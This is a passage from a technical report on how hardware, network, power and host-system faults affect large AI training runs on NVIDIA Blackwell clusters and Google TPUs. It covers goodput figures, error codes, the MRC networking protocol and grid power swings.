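By the same measure, Meta's Llama 3 run on H100s had 0.47 interruptions and its later H100 job had 0.29, so the GB300 run stopped about 1.8 times as often per GPU as the first and nearly three times as often as the second. This doesn't mean the chip is that much less reliable, because Reflection's causes include expired login credentials and power events that disabled the entire fleet, and its recoveries may not be quite equivalent to Meta's interruptions. Reflection's engineers found that the frequency depended more on the cluster than on their training software, and results from Meta's two A100 clusters suggested the same.

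After a failure, the job typically took 9.7 minutes to complete its first new step. It then needed a median of 50 minutes to reach 95% of its normal efficiency. In 19 cases it crashed again before it had fully recovered its speed. At one failure every 4.7 hours, chance alone would produce about 17 crashes within 50 minutes of a restart, so the 19 crashes are little evidence of bad repairs.

Reflection measures goodput, the share of elapsed time spent on training steps that end up in the final model. It was 77% over the whole run, which leaves about 80 lost hours after subtracting time for other uses. If all 103 recoveries had taken the median time, they would account for only 17 of those hours. Repeated work and some much longer outages must explain most of the rest.

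For the last fifth of the training steps, the team relaunched the job with the fixes it had collected, and goodput rose from 73.2% to 92.3%. Some of that rise may have little to do with failures, because the 1.7 days of other uses count as lost time. If all of that time fell before the relaunch, excluding it would raise the earlier figure to about 81%. The gain is still large for three weeks of experience with the same racks. It came from better alert thresholds, a different checkpoint frequency, stronger detection of hardware faults and other software changes.

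Goodput affects whether the new hardware is worth buying. Patel and Nishball put the total cost of owning and running a GB200 at about 1.6 times that of an H100. If a GB200 cluster did useful work 77% of the time and an H100 cluster 95%, the GB200 would need to be 1.6 × 0.95/0.77 ≈ 2 times as fast to break even.

Reflection then used about 10,500 GB300s for four weeks of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from the scores. Around 80% of the machines were generating attempts, and most of their failures did not stop the other machines. The team recorded 99 failures, and software resolved 89 of them automatically. One fault took down several racks at once, and about 7% of the groups of attempts in a batch were lost. Independent eight-GPU servers would fail on that scale only if they shared a power supply, a network switch or something similar.

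The *Beam Model Technical Report* attributes NVLink faults across these runs mostly to failed switches, whereas Patel and Nishball had singled out the backplane a year earlier. This is weak evidence that the backplane's copper cables have improved, because an error at the switch end of a link can also come from a bad cable.

### Why Reflection left two trays free

A spare compute tray can only replace a failed one in its own rack, since a tray in another rack can't join that rack's NVLink group. Reflection therefore gave its main job 16 of the 18 trays in each rack. The other two ran less important work and served as spares.

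Suppose that 1% of trays are out of service at any moment, independently of each other. This rate is invented, but it shows how the arithmetic works. The chance that at least one of a rack's 18 trays is down is

1 − 0.99^18 ≈ 17%

Reflection's 6,144 GPUs came from 96 racks. If the job needed all 18 trays in each rack, about 16 racks would have too few working trays at any time. With one spare tray per rack, one or two racks would have too few, and with two spares, usually none would. But keeping two spares per rack takes 11% of the GPUs away from the main job. With 768 eight-GPU servers, any spare could replace any failed machine, and about 16 spares, or 2%, would nearly always be enough at the same failure rate.

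Reflection had other reasons for its choice, including that it was convenient to take the same number of trays from every rack and that it could pick the 16 that performed best. Spare trays don't help when a switch fails, because they depend on the same switches. An operator who bought the same number of spares as for an H100 cluster would probably have had too few.

### Error codes without a history

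NVIDIA's September 2024 list of Xid codes (NVIDIA, 2024) used 74 for an NVLink error, and its highest code was 140. The catalog now includes codes 144 to 150 for NVLink faults. In every record available so far, these codes appear on Blackwell hardware. NVIDIA mentions 145 and 150 for the GB200 and 149 and 150 for the GB300, and operators of B200 servers have logged 145 and 149. An alert set only for Xid 74 would miss all of the new codes.

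The new codes are also harder to read. According to NVIDIA's *Analyzing Xid Errors with the Xid Catalog*, an engineer has to match the code and a subcode, then check individual bits in another field, as well as the error status and the severity. The encoding has two versions, and the driver version determines which applies. Further rules cover combinations of codes. Decoding all this by hand is tedious, but a program can do it easily if the log includes the driver version and the complete message.

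The log may not contain enough evidence, though. Google Cloud's *Generate NVIDIA bug report for Blackwell GPUs* warns that the standard report leaves out the physical state of the NVLink connections, the GPU's internal register values and raw diagnostic data from the firmware. To include them, customers have to install an additional NVIDIA package before generating the report. On the GB200, a missing file link could also keep out data about the NVLink component whose errors are reported as Xid 149. An agent might read the default report in seconds, but both it and an engineer would still lack the evidence they need.

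An error code doesn't always mean that the part it names has broken. On GB300 racks, NVIDIA fixed a switch setting that caused brief congestion to be handled as a fault, which disabled the port and logged a form of Xid 149. This could explain some of the failed switches in Reflection's record, though its report doesn't give the subcodes or firmware versions. Another update changed the power settings, which made rare uncorrectable memory errors less likely.

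A third GB300 fault appeared only after about 67 days of continuous running. A counter in the chip's NVLink firmware overflowed, the driver hung, and the log showed Xid 150. A burn-in of a few weeks could not have found this. If an operator had started a whole cluster on the same day, many of its GPUs could have failed at nearly the same time two months later. Restarting them would presumably have cleared the fault for another 67 days, so anyone who also replaced a part would have had good reason to think the new part had fixed it.

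Power-management faults also returned with Blackwell, after appearing on Delta's A100s but not on its H100s. NVIDIA had to fix a timing error between the GB300's driver and firmware that made the power-management unit stop more often. Knowing that this unit could fail was useful again, although the cause and the fix were new.

### Blackwell in ordinary servers

Some Blackwell faults do not come from the rack. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), by the software company Lablup, covers 504 B200s in 63 conventional eight-GPU servers, with 55 days of telemetry from the second half of 2025. A South Korean group of companies used 60 of the servers to train a 102-billion-parameter model and kept three as spares.

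The cluster went down 14 times, with 21 failures on individual servers. Xid codes identified the server and the time in only ten of these failures, six of which involved NVLink. The other 11 were three GPU faults without a code, four slow servers and four unexplained failures.

That share would be unusually high on most clusters. Lablup cites figures from ByteDance, where NVLink errors made up 1.7% of failures in clusters with more than 10,000 GPUs. Delta's H100s logged no NVLink errors in 2.1 million GPU-hours. At Lablup's rate of one per 111,000 GPU-hours, they would have had about 19.

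But the sample is small. The six NVLink failures come from only four servers, because two servers had two each. One of those two also had a failure of its onboard system processor, so it accounts for three of the ten coded failures. NVLink failure rates had already varied about tenfold between sites with A100s. Lablup's figures are a reason to watch the links on new B200 servers closely, but they don't show that Blackwell's links are generally worse.

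In total, the cluster had about 4.2 shutdowns per 1,000 servers a day, close to the Llama 3 run's rate of 3.8 interruptions. The 4.2 figure is based on only 14 events, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 2.3 to 7.1.

Lablup then looked for early warnings of failure. Since all 60 servers were doing the same work, a failing one should stand out from the other 59. The team had 751 metrics, from GPU temperatures to storage requests, and used about 305 of them. No single metric stood out consistently across types of failure. Even when the same server had two similar NVLink failures, the strongest signals differed. In the published examples, the metrics jump or collapse at the moment of the error, which helps locate a failed server but gives no time to act.

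One case did develop slowly. A GPU kept replacing faulty memory rows after correctable errors. The number of replacements reached 254 over 55 days, with most of the increase in about a week. NVIDIA tells operators they can ignore correctable errors, and no Xid code ever appeared. But the server eventually lost contact with the GPU, and the operators replaced it. One GPU can't establish that such a surge predicts failure, but it suggests that an alert for surges in row replacements would be useful, and operators following NVIDIA's guidance would not have set one.

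The slow servers were even harder to find. They produced no error codes, and the operators did not measure the speed of each training step, so they noticed these servers only by comparing whole sessions. Three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators left a server out of a job. Similarly, a few lemon nodes caused a large part of Meta's trouble.

### Faults that small tests missed

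The most serious surprise on Lablup's cluster was in storage. Tests with two to four servers went well, but with 60, loading the training data took more than eight hours instead of a few minutes. Each server's network traffic looked normal, and the application logs showed only a delay. The teams found the cause when they put the application, scheduler, network and storage records on one timeline. The program was supposed to read large continuous blocks, but the storage system received so many small, scattered requests that they overwhelmed the part that tracks files. Splitting the data by GPU process and adjusting the storage software cut the loading time to under eight minutes.

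This fault could have occurred with H100s. It is relevant to new generations because operators often judge new hardware by a small pilot, and this fault did not show up in the pilot. The diagnosis also required data from several companies, so an engineer or agent with access to only one company's logs could not have made it.

Other early problems were specific to the chip. Triton, a widely used compiler for GPU kernels, did not yet support the cluster's version of NVIDIA's CUDA software, so some programs failed to compile. Errors also occurred in the code for attention, the operation a language model uses to relate the words of a text to each other. When Reflection moved to Blackwell, a new attention kernel gave incorrect results at a size the team had used in earlier models, so the team chose a smaller size for the final model after finding no loss of quality.

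### What NVLink 6 changes

Vera Rubin racks use the sixth generation of NVLink, whose new features closely match the GB200's weak points. According to NVIDIA's July 2026 description, technicians can replace switch trays while the rack is running, and the rack can work with some of its trays missing. Traffic can move to other links when one fails, and operators can update the switch software without stopping the system. The control software is supposed to keep running after the loss of a management controller, and finer measurements on each link should make faulty parts easier to find.

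Some of this builds on what Blackwell racks already had. NVIDIA's instructions for managing an NVL72 rack show the 72 GPUs in a mode called "adaptive bandwidth", which suggests that they can keep running with fewer working links. The new switch trays hold four chips instead of two, but the rack still has nine trays, so removing one still cuts the rack's NVLink bandwidth by about 11%.

NVIDIA has published no failure rates for these features, and the faster links could cause errors often enough to offset the better recovery. If the features work as described, some habits learned on GB200 will become wasteful. For example, an operator who restarts all nine switch trays after a fault in one would stop 72 GPUs for a repair that can be done on the new rack while it is running.

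## What faults do new networks, power and host systems bring?

Most faults in new networks, power and host systems slow training without stopping it, and many don't appear in the error log. A new accelerator generation usually comes with a different host processor, faster network adapters and heavier power equipment, each with settings that few people have tried at scale. A cluster with no broken parts can therefore still train well below its normal speed.

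### Four slow clusters

NVIDIA's Exemplar Cloud program validates a cloud company's cluster if it reaches at least 95% of the training speed of NVIDIA's own reference system. In July 2026 NVIDIA reported that clusters with identical hardware routinely fell 8% to 12% short, often because several settings each slowed training by a few percent. These losses compound, so four settings that each reduce speed by 3% leave 0.97^4 ≈ 89% of it. NVIDIA described four investigations, some into much larger gaps.

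**GB200 in virtual machines.** Cloud companies often run customers' programs in virtual machines, which imitate separate computers in software. On one GB200 cluster, each DeepSeek-V3 training step took 12% to 14% longer in a virtual machine than on a reference system with the same hardware and no virtual machine. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a few of its many sub-networks for each piece of text and launches many tiny kernels. Llama 3 70B, which has no such sub-networks, ran within 3% of the reference, so an operator who tested only that model would have missed the slowdown. Speed tests of a single processor core also looked normal.

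Engineers then recorded the host processors' activity for 30 seconds and found that 24% of their time went to one function, which sends commands to the unit that translates the memory addresses used by devices into physical ones. Whenever a program releases memory, this unit has to discard old translations. In a virtual machine, each request to discard them interrupted the program, went to the host and waited in a single queue. NVIDIA's Grace processor can give virtual machines their own hardware queues, but this cluster's software hadn't enabled the feature, and enabling it closed the gap.

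Recording where a processor spends its time would have revealed the bottleneck on any machine. But the fix depended on a fact about Grace that an engineer who had worked only with x86 servers would have had little reason to know.

An H100 cluster trained Llama 3 70B 12% more slowly than the reference, although both ran the same communication library and software package. The busy cores in its host processors were running at 3.0 GHz instead of their rated 3.8 GHz. The server's firmware kept idle cores in a light sleep so that they could wake quickly, but they still drew power from a budget shared with the busy cores. Letting the idle cores sleep deeply recovered about 4%.

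Two placement problems accounted for most of the remaining gap. About 18% of the training program's memory accesses went to a distant part of the server's memory. The virtual machine software also ran its housekeeping on the same cores that loaded the training data, which caused stalls of 50 to 100 milliseconds. After engineers put the housekeeping and data loading on separate cores and kept the training program close to its memory, a 3% gap remained, which they traced to a network setting.

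The shared power budget explains the largest single gain. Older know-how had contributed to the problem, because light sleep is a common default for servers that must respond quickly. *Guard*, a 2026 paper from Amazon by Liu, Patni and colleagues, confirms that host settings affect training speed. On Amazon's clusters, bad processor settings reduced it by up to 15% with the same GPUs. The right number of cores depended on the model, and mixture-of-experts models needed more.

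**GB300 with a new network adapter.** A GB300 cluster with ConnectX-8 adapters, which give each node 1.6 terabits per second, had a 31% gap. Single nodes performed normally, and the problem appeared only at 512 GPUs. A trace showed GPUs waiting for two operations in which they collect or add up each other's data. The engineers tested several explanations, including memory placement and library versions, before they found the setting that mattered, which was the number of queues the communication library used for each network connection. The default was one. Using four cut the step time from 1.09 to 0.83 seconds on NVIDIA's own reference cluster, so the default had been a poor choice there too. The two operations became 229 milliseconds faster in total, which would explain most of the 260 milliseconds saved.

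The engineers solved this by testing the network with messages of the size the model sends, changing one setting at a time, and checking the result in training. That method will stay useful, but the value of four may not, since NVIDIA warns that on other networks the same setting may only give the host processor more work.

A virtualized B200 cluster ran 13% to 53% below the reference because the training container lacked a file describing how the GPUs and adapters were connected. A container isolates a program with its own files and settings, and nobody had made the virtual machine's copy of the file available inside it. Without the file, the communication library used an inferred layout and reported no error. Network tests on the virtual machine gave normal results, which pointed away from the real cause, but the same operations were two to four times slower inside the container. Engineers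 found the cause by comparing the settings visible in the two places.

Solving the problem required no knowledge of Blackwell. The rule of running a test in the same place as the job would have worked just as well on an A100.

General methods found the cause in all four cases, though the GB200 and GB300 repairs also required knowledge of new products. But NVIDIA chose these cases as lessons and is unlikely to have included failed investigations. None of the tests required touching the hardware, so an agent could in principle have run them all. It would have needed access to the host for the GB200 case and to the firmware settings for the H100 case, and cloud customers often have neither.

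### Network links that are slow but still work

Communication libraries can hide broken hardware as well as missing files. On Amazon's clusters, each GPU has its own network adapter. When one fails, NVIDIA's library sends that GPU's traffic through another GPU's adapter, typically GPU 0's, without raising a hardware alert. The second adapter then carries twice its normal load. In the case Liu and colleagues describe, the only visible sign of a dead adapter was that training steps took 8.7 seconds instead of 8.4, a slowdown of less than 4%.

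Engineers use the term gray failure for a part that still works, but badly. Dirty fiber connectors, aging optical modules and overheating can cause one. In simulations of training on 96 A100s, *RAPID-LLM* (2025) found that a link with a quarter of its bandwidth left could slow training more than a dead link. The simulated network sent traffic around the dead link but kept using the degraded one.

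Software that plans communication in advance has the same weakness. In *MCCL*, Ferrero, Castellano and colleagues (2026) simulated 16 GPUs and reduced one GPU's link speed by 50% to 88%. Every fixed plan slowed to the speed of the bad link. Recalculating the plan for the actual link speeds made communication up to 7.1 times faster. Gray failures caused by congestion last 72 minutes on average, according to earlier measurements they cite. At 8.4 seconds a step, that would affect about 500 steps.

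Slow jobs are common, but the network is often not the cause, so a slow step is weak evidence of a bad link. *From Detection to Recovery* cites two studies of production clusters. In one, 59% of jobs with 512 to 1,024 GPUs had slow components, and jobs finished about 35% late on average. The other found stragglers in 42.5% of jobs and attributed them mainly to software problems, such as uneven division of work.

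Amazon's system compares nodes with one another during training, then takes suspect nodes out of service and tests them under a realistic load. It tracks GPU clocks and temperatures as well as network traffic, because heat can produce the same symptom as a network fault. One GPU's clock fell from 1.93 to 1.38 GHz as the GPU warmed from 50 to 77°C. With the system in use, the variation in step time between runs fell from 20% to 1%. Like Meta's tool for hung jobs, this comparison doesn't require a list of known faults.

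### How Multipath Reliable Connection works

RoCE, the usual protocol for training over Ethernet, sends each connection's traffic along a single path. Switches choose the path by hashing the connection's addresses, so the choice is effectively random. Training involves a few very large transfers, and at least two are likely to share a link. With ten transfers and 32 links, the chance of this is 79%. If a packet is lost, the sender also has to resend everything it sent after that packet.

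In May 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft, NVIDIA, AMD, Broadcom and Intel released a replacement called Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC). OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026) says that all of the company's largest GB200 supercomputers use it, including one with Oracle in Abilene, Texas, as do Microsoft's Fairwater supercomputers. MRC works as follows:

1. When a connection opens, the network adapter selects a set of paths, typically 128 to 256, and sends successive packets along different ones.
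2. Packets now arrive out of order, so each carries its final address in memory and the receiving adapter can store it immediately.
3. The receiver reports which packets have arrived, and the sender repeats only the missing ones.
4. If a switch marks a packet because a queue is building up, the sender avoids that path for a while. If a packet disappears, the sender stops using the path at once and switches to a spare.
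5. Small test packets check the abandoned paths in the background, and the sender can use a path again once enough of them get through.

Congestion at the receiver could make a healthy path look broken. To prevent this, an overloaded switch can cut off a packet's contents and forward only the header. The receiver then requests the packet again, and the sender doesn't treat the path as faulty.

*Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI and Microsoft redesigned the network around the MRC protocol. They split each 800-gigabit adapter into four or eight slower ports, each on a separate network, or plane. A switch with 64 fast ports can serve 512 slower ones, so two layers of switches can connect 131,072 GPUs. The usual design needs three layers to connect half as many.

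They also turned off dynamic routing, in which switches work out new routes after a failure. With MRC, the sender writes the whole route into each packet's address, and the switches follow fixed tables. MRC can stop using a bad path within tens of microseconds, whereas OpenAI says a conventional network can take seconds or tens of seconds to settle on new routes.

### Which faults MRC hides, and which remain

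The table shows what happened in production or what would happen because of how these networks are designed. First-layer switches connect directly to the servers, and second-layer switches connect the first-layer switches to each other.

| What fails | Effect on a training job |
|---|---|
| Link between two switches | No measurable effect, even with several brief failures a minute |
| Second-layer switch | Short dip when it stopped forwarding packets, none when it rebooted |
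| One link between an adapter and a switch | Brief interruption, then one-eighth or one-quarter less bandwidth on that adapter |
| Optical module on a first-layer switch | About 25% slower for a minute |
| Optical module on an adapter | All its connections fail |

The faulty module affected only three of the job's roughly 12,500 nodes (50,000 GPUs), but the whole job slowed by 25% because the other nodes had to wait for those three. The job didn't crash, and it returned to full speed without losing a node. OpenAI says that before MRC, a failed link between an adapter and its switch would have stopped the job.

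Araujo and colleagues compared MRC with RoCE on small testbeds because they had no large cluster for a direct comparison. On a testbed with 64 GPUs, RoCE with a single connection reached about half of the possible speed in a common operation, and adding connections helped up to about eight. In another operation, where every GPU sends to every other, 16 connections did slightly worse than one. A single MRC connection did better than RoCE in both operations, but MRC also had four planes and RoCE had one, so the comparison isn't purely between protocols. When the team made the adapters drop 0.1% of packets, MRC hardly slowed for large messages. At 1%, MRC fell to about a third of the intended speed and RoCE was almost unusable.

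These results suggest that some recent know-how will soon be unnecessary. Engineers often add queues or connections to spread RoCE traffic over more paths, but MRC does this within one connection. The setting that fixed the GB300 cluster may therefore matter much less on a network with MRC.

Some maintenance habits are also out of date. OpenAI's engineers used to take an unreliable link out of service before repairing it. They now leave it running, because MRC uses it only when it works. They can also reboot a second-layer switch without coordinating with the people training a model, and did so four times during one job.

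The remaining faults need different expertise. MRC deliberately sends equal traffic over all planes, so one weak plane can hold back the others. If an adapter's link to its switch loses many packets without failing completely, MRC can't reliably identify which end is at fault and may keep using the plane. A separate program, Clustermapper, is used to locate such faults. It tests every link each millisecond by sending packets to the nearest switch and back, and to a second-layer switch and back. If only the longer trip fails, the fault is between the switches. Ordinary single-path traffic on the same network could also overload one plane. So could many dead links in a plane, though Araujo and colleagues have not seen this in production.

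A more general danger of spreading packets is that many transfers will use the same bad link. *SpraySense* (Krebs, Amir and colleagues, 2026) simulated a network whose switches spread packets over eight paths. One link dropped 3% of its packets, so each affected transfer lost only 0.375% of its packets. Yet the 99th percentile of completion times, which only the slowest 1% of operations exceed, rose by 14.7%. This figure doesn't apply directly to MRC, whose senders can abandon a path after a loss, but it matters for operators who let their switches spread the traffic.

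MRC also turns some crashes into slowdowns, which are easier to miss. A job that has lost one-eighth of an adapter's bandwidth keeps running, so operators need to monitor step times and port states more closely than before. MRC runs on adapters from NVIDIA, AMD and Broadcom, so experience with it should carry over between brands, though not completely, because each manufacturer can use its own rules for choosing paths.

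### Why thousands of GPUs can disturb the power grid

Synchronous training also makes GPUs' power draw rise and fall together. They use close to their maximum power while they calculate and much less while they exchange results or save a checkpoint. In an ordinary data center, the swings from thousands of unrelated jobs even out, but in a training cluster they add up.

*EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) reports that an H100's power draw can fall by 80% almost instantly, and estimates that a job with 50,000 GPUs might swing between 35 and 7 megawatts. Even a fast gas turbine can change its output by only 10 to 20 megawatts a minute, so it would need 1.4 to 2.8 minutes to follow. A GB300 can draw twice as much power as an H100. If its power fell by the same share, the swing for 50,000 GPUs would be 56 megawatts instead of 28.

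The frequency of the power swings matters as well as their size. Choukse, Warrier and colleagues (2025), in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, analyzed power readings from a large training job on H100s at Microsoft. Most of the variation was between 0.2 and 3 hertz, or from one swing every five seconds to three a second. Parts of the grid have natural frequencies at which small, regular pushes can build up into large oscillations. These are below 1 hertz for long transmission lines and roughly 1 to 2.5 hertz for neighboring power plants, so both overlap with the training job's range. Turbine shafts resonate at about 7 hertz and above, but they are still at some risk because abrupt swings also contain weaker, higher-frequency components.

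In January 2019 a faulty power plant in Florida set off oscillations that spread across the grid and stopped only when the plant went out of service. The source was about 200 megawatts, and Choukse and colleagues warn that a large training job could exceed that. The 2019 event caused no serious disruption, and they don't report any damage from a training job. But Jensen and colleagues write that some new data centers have already failed to get approval because of this risk.

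### Remedies that create new problems

The quickest remedy for power swings is to give idle GPUs pointless work. Choukse and colleagues built a program called Firefly that runs matrix multiplications whenever a GPU's activity drops. It slowed training by less than 5%, but it wasted energy, and checking GPU activity every millisecond used many processor cores. The GPU's reliable power readings arrive only every 100 milliseconds, too slowly to catch the faster swings. A fault in the pointless work could also crash the real training job.

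The GB200 has a built-in alternative that lets operators limit how quickly a GPU's power rises or falls and set a minimum of up to 90% of its rated power. In a simulation based on the H100 readings, the 90% setting increased energy use by 10.5%. GPUs can also briefly exceed their rated power by 10%, so even at this setting, power can vary by 20% of the rated level. For a 100-megawatt job, that is 20 megawatts, too much for a utility that allows only 10. The feature wears out with use, and a counter on the GPU tracks how much of the feature's life remains.

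Storing energy wastes less of it. The GB300's power supplies contain capacitors that charge when the GPUs draw little power and discharge when they draw more. NVIDIA fitted the new supplies to a GB200 rack and measured a 30% lower peak demand from the grid during training (NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* describes the test). Each GPU has 65 joules of storage. If its power fell from 1,400 to 280 watts, the capacitors could cover the difference for only

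65 / (1,400 − 280) ≈ 0.06 seconds

Longer pauses, such as when a job ends or stalls, need a different method. The GB300 keeps its GPUs drawing power in a "burner" mode and then reduces the power gradually. Jensen and colleagues instead built a power unit with batteries that spreads sudden changes in power draw over 30 seconds or more, without help from the training software. Their prototype handles 10 kilowatts, less than a tenth of what a GB300 rack needs.

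Choukse and colleagues recommend combining GPU controls with storage in each rack. They also recommend a monitoring system that detects dangerous frequencies and, as a last resort, cuts power to part of the data center. To an engineer who saw only the GPU logs, the power cut would look like a sudden hardware failure.

The power controls could also make slow or stalled hardware harder to detect. Liu and colleagues found that nodes drawing 10% to 15% less power than average were often slow, even when their other readings looked normal. A high minimum power setting could hide that clue. A stalled GPU in burner mode may also look busy to an engineer who checks only its power.

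Power limits also slow recovery. OpenAI and Microsoft have to start large jobs gradually to avoid destabilizing the grid, so a team that finds a fault in one minute instead of ten can't always bring the cluster back to full speed nine minutes sooner. Utilities also differ in the power swings they permit, so operators who move the same racks to another region may have to work out the settings again.

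## Do Google's TPU generations reset know-how in the same way?

Google's training TPUs have changed less between generations than NVIDIA's systems did between Hopper and Blackwell, so more of its engineers' software and methods should still work on each new chip. It is hard to say whether this also shortens the early months of unfamiliar faults, because Google has published very little about how any TPU generation failed when it was new.

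TPUs are a useful comparison because one company designs the chip, the compiler, the network and much of the training software. Google also faced some of the NVL72's problems years earlier. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) dates Google's move to liquid cooling to 2018, when the company connected 1,024 TPU v3 chips in one scale-up group.

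### How a TPU pod works

Google calls such a group a pod. Each chip has its own router, so a pod needs no equivalent of the NVLink switch chip. Since TPU v4, the chips in the large training pods have been connected in a three-dimensional grid, with six links per chip. Links at each edge of the grid wrap around to the opposite edge, which makes it a 3D torus.

The building block is a cube of 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 chips in 16 servers. Copper cables connect the chips within a cube, and 16 optical fibers leave each of its six faces. Fibers from matching positions on opposite faces go to the same switch, so a pod needs 6 × 16 / 2 = 48 switches.

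These are optical circuit switches, in which tiny mirrors tilt to steer light from one fiber into another. They don't read the data, so they work like a plugboard that software can rewire. When a job starts, the software picks healthy cubes anywhere in the pod and sets the mirrors to join them into one grid. If a server fails, the software can swap its cube for a healthy one and restart the job from a checkpoint.

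If each server works 99% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all 1,024 servers in a v4 pod work at once is 0.99^1024, or about 0.003%. The chance that all 16 servers in a cube work is 0.99^16, or about 85%, so about 54 of the 64 cubes are usable at any moment, and the switches can connect them wherever they are in the pod. Zu, Ghaffarkhah and colleagues (2024), in *Resiliency at Scale*, estimate that without the switches, each server would have to work 99.9% of the time to support a job on 1,024 servers.

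The drawback is that one bad chip removes 64 chips from a large job, whereas a failed compute tray in an NVL72 rack removes four.

### Availability on TPU v4 and Ironwood

Zu and colleagues describe two years of running TPU v4. On an average day, 0.08% of the servers, 0.005% of the link cables and 0.04% of the optical switches failed. For one pod, that is about 0.8 server failures a day, 0.3 failures a day among the 6,144 optical links and one switch failure every 52 days, or one failure of any kind about every 21 hours.

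Google reported 99.98% availability for these systems. This figure measures whether the system could supply working chips, but about 1% of training jobs still had a hardware outage.

Optical switches rarely fail, but a failure affects every cube in the pod. The software then sends packets around the missing links, adding at most one hop in each dimension. In Google's tests on nine workloads, this made training steps 0.5% to 8.6% slower, and 2.6% slower for the one large language model. Engineers were still correcting the switches well after their introduction, when Google upgraded parts across the whole fleet to make them more reliable.

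*Cluster-level reliability for trillion-parameter models on TPUs* (Vasudev and Pichika, 2026) reports that customers using Ironwood, the seventh TPU generation, can expect at least 130 of a pod's 144 cubes to be healthy at the same time for 95% of the month, and at least 125 for 99% of it. The paper uses a binomial model, which assumes that cubes fail independently. Under that model, the first figure implies that each cube is healthy about 93.5% of the time. At least 125 cubes would then be healthy 99.9% of the time, so either Google's 99% is deliberately cautious or several cubes sometimes fail together.

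A job on 130 cubes leaves out 10% of the pod, almost the same share as the 11% that Reflection kept out of its main job on GB300 racks. Optical switching lets any spare cube replace a failed one, but many chips must still be kept spare because each fault takes so many out of service. In both cases, less important work can use the spare capacity.

### What stayed the same and what changed

According to Jouppi and colleagues, a diagram of TPU v2 from 2017 still describes every training TPU through Ironwood. Each has two large cores with matrix units, high-bandwidth memory and direct links to other TPUs. All of them also use the XLA compiler, which translates a model into instructions for the chip. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) describes the same grid and compiler, with larger changes around the chip.

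| Generation | Kept | New to the people who run it |
|---|---|---|
| TPU v3 (2018) | Core design, flat grid, XLA | Liquid cooling, pods four times as large |
| TPU v4 (2021) | Core design, liquid cooling, XLA | 3D grid, cubes, optical switches |
| TPU v5p (2023) | All of the above | Pods of 8,960 chips, three times the memory per chip |
| Ironwood (2025) | All of the above | Two compute dies per package, FP8, built-in checks for wrong results |
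| TPU 8t (2026) | 3D grid, optical switches, XLA | 4-bit numbers, Arm host processors, a separate scale-out network, direct access to storage |

Some TPUs do not use the 3D torus. *Gemma* (2024), a report on some of Google's smaller models, describes training on TPU v5e, which has flat grids of 256 chips. The table omits Trillium, the sixth generation, because Jouppi and colleagues class it as a chip mainly for running finished models. TPU 8i, the counterpart of 8t for serving and the later stages of training, replaces the 3D torus with a layout called Boardfly, which cuts the longest route between 1,024 chips from 16 hops to seven. What engineers know about traffic on a torus will therefore be less useful on 8i.

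The compiler hides large changes from programmers. Ironwood's instructions are more than 50% wider than TPU v2's, and Google doesn't try to keep old compiled programs working, so engineers recompile the model. Gupta and Mugazambi say that code for Ironwood also runs on the eighth generation. It may not run at full speed, however. Google also offers a language for hand-written kernels, and code tuned to one chip's memory and matrix units may well need retuning for the next.

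TPU 8t changes much more outside the chip. Earlier generations used Google's general data-center network between pods, but 8t has a dedicated one called Virgo. *Introducing Virgo Network, Google's scale-out AI data center fabric* (Siman-Tov and Singh, 2026) describes independent switching planes that keep faults from spreading, much like the networks that OpenAI and Microsoft built around MRC. It also describes automatic detection of stragglers and, as a new feature, hung nodes. Engineers can reuse the general methods for these old problems, but they will have to relearn what normal traffic looks like.

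The racks have changed too. ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that Google is cooling the optical parts with liquid for the first time, and that a pod of 9,600 chips fills 300 racks; that is 32 chips per rack. A TPU v4 cube fitted into one rack, so if Google has kept the 64-chip cube, each cube now spans two racks.

### How the Gemini runs handled failures

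The best public evidence of how TPUs fail during large training runs comes from two reports by Google's Gemini Team. The first, *Gemini* (2023), describes training the team's largest model, Gemini Ultra, on TPU v4 pods in several data centers. Reading checkpoints from storage would have been too slow, so the software kept redundant copies of the model in the accelerators' memory and recovered from an intact copy after a failure. Goodput for Google's largest job rose from 85% to 97%, even though the job used far more hardware than earlier ones.

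Google had run TPU v4 in production since 2020, so the gain shows how much software improvements can add on hardware that engineers already know.

The second report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), covers the first Gemini family trained on TPU v5p. The run used several 8,960-chip pods in different data centers, and hardware failures interrupted it several times an hour. The software divided the chips into slices that processed different data. When a slice failed, the run lost tens of seconds and then continued at about 97% of normal speed until the slice recovered. Without this feature, each failure would have stopped the whole run for ten minutes or more while it waited for replacement machines. With three failures an hour, that would have wasted about half the run's time.

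The run spent 93.4% of its time computing. Reconfiguration took about half of the rest, and rare cases in which it failed took the other half. Jouppi and colleagues compare the 93% with Gemini Ultra's 97% as similar measures, but the earlier report counted only time spent on useful new steps. In the Gemini 2.5 run, about 4.5% of the computed steps were repeats or rollbacks made while engineers debugged the model. Leaving them out gives

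0.934 × (1 − 0.045) ≈ 89%

The lower figure doesn't show that TPU v5p was worse hardware, because the run was larger and debugging a model can require rollbacks even when the chips work perfectly.

The interruption rate is more suggestive. At TPU v4's overall rate of about 1.15 failures per pod per day, two interruptions an hour would require roughly 170,000 chips, or 19 v5p pods. Google hasn't published how many pods the run used. Either the run was about that large, or v5p failed more often per chip, or the two reports count failures differently. If v5p did fail more often, the failure rate changed even though the design was familiar.

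No comparable account of Gemini 3 or Gemini 4 has appeared. Even Jouppi and colleagues' retrospective, from June 2026, uses the Gemini 2.5 figures.

### Finding wrong numbers by replay

During the Gemini Ultra run, the team expected silent data corruption to affect training every week or two. To find the faulty chips, it used deterministic replay, which repeats a step and checks that the result is identical, as Meta's single-server test does. The team also tested idle machines for corruption and kept spare cubes ready.

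For Gemini 2.5, the team automated the search:

1. The software watches measurements from each training step and immediately repeats a step that looks suspicious.
2. Each accelerator produces checksums, short numbers that summarize its intermediate results.
3. Comparing the checksums shows which accelerator introduced the error, and the software removes it from the job.

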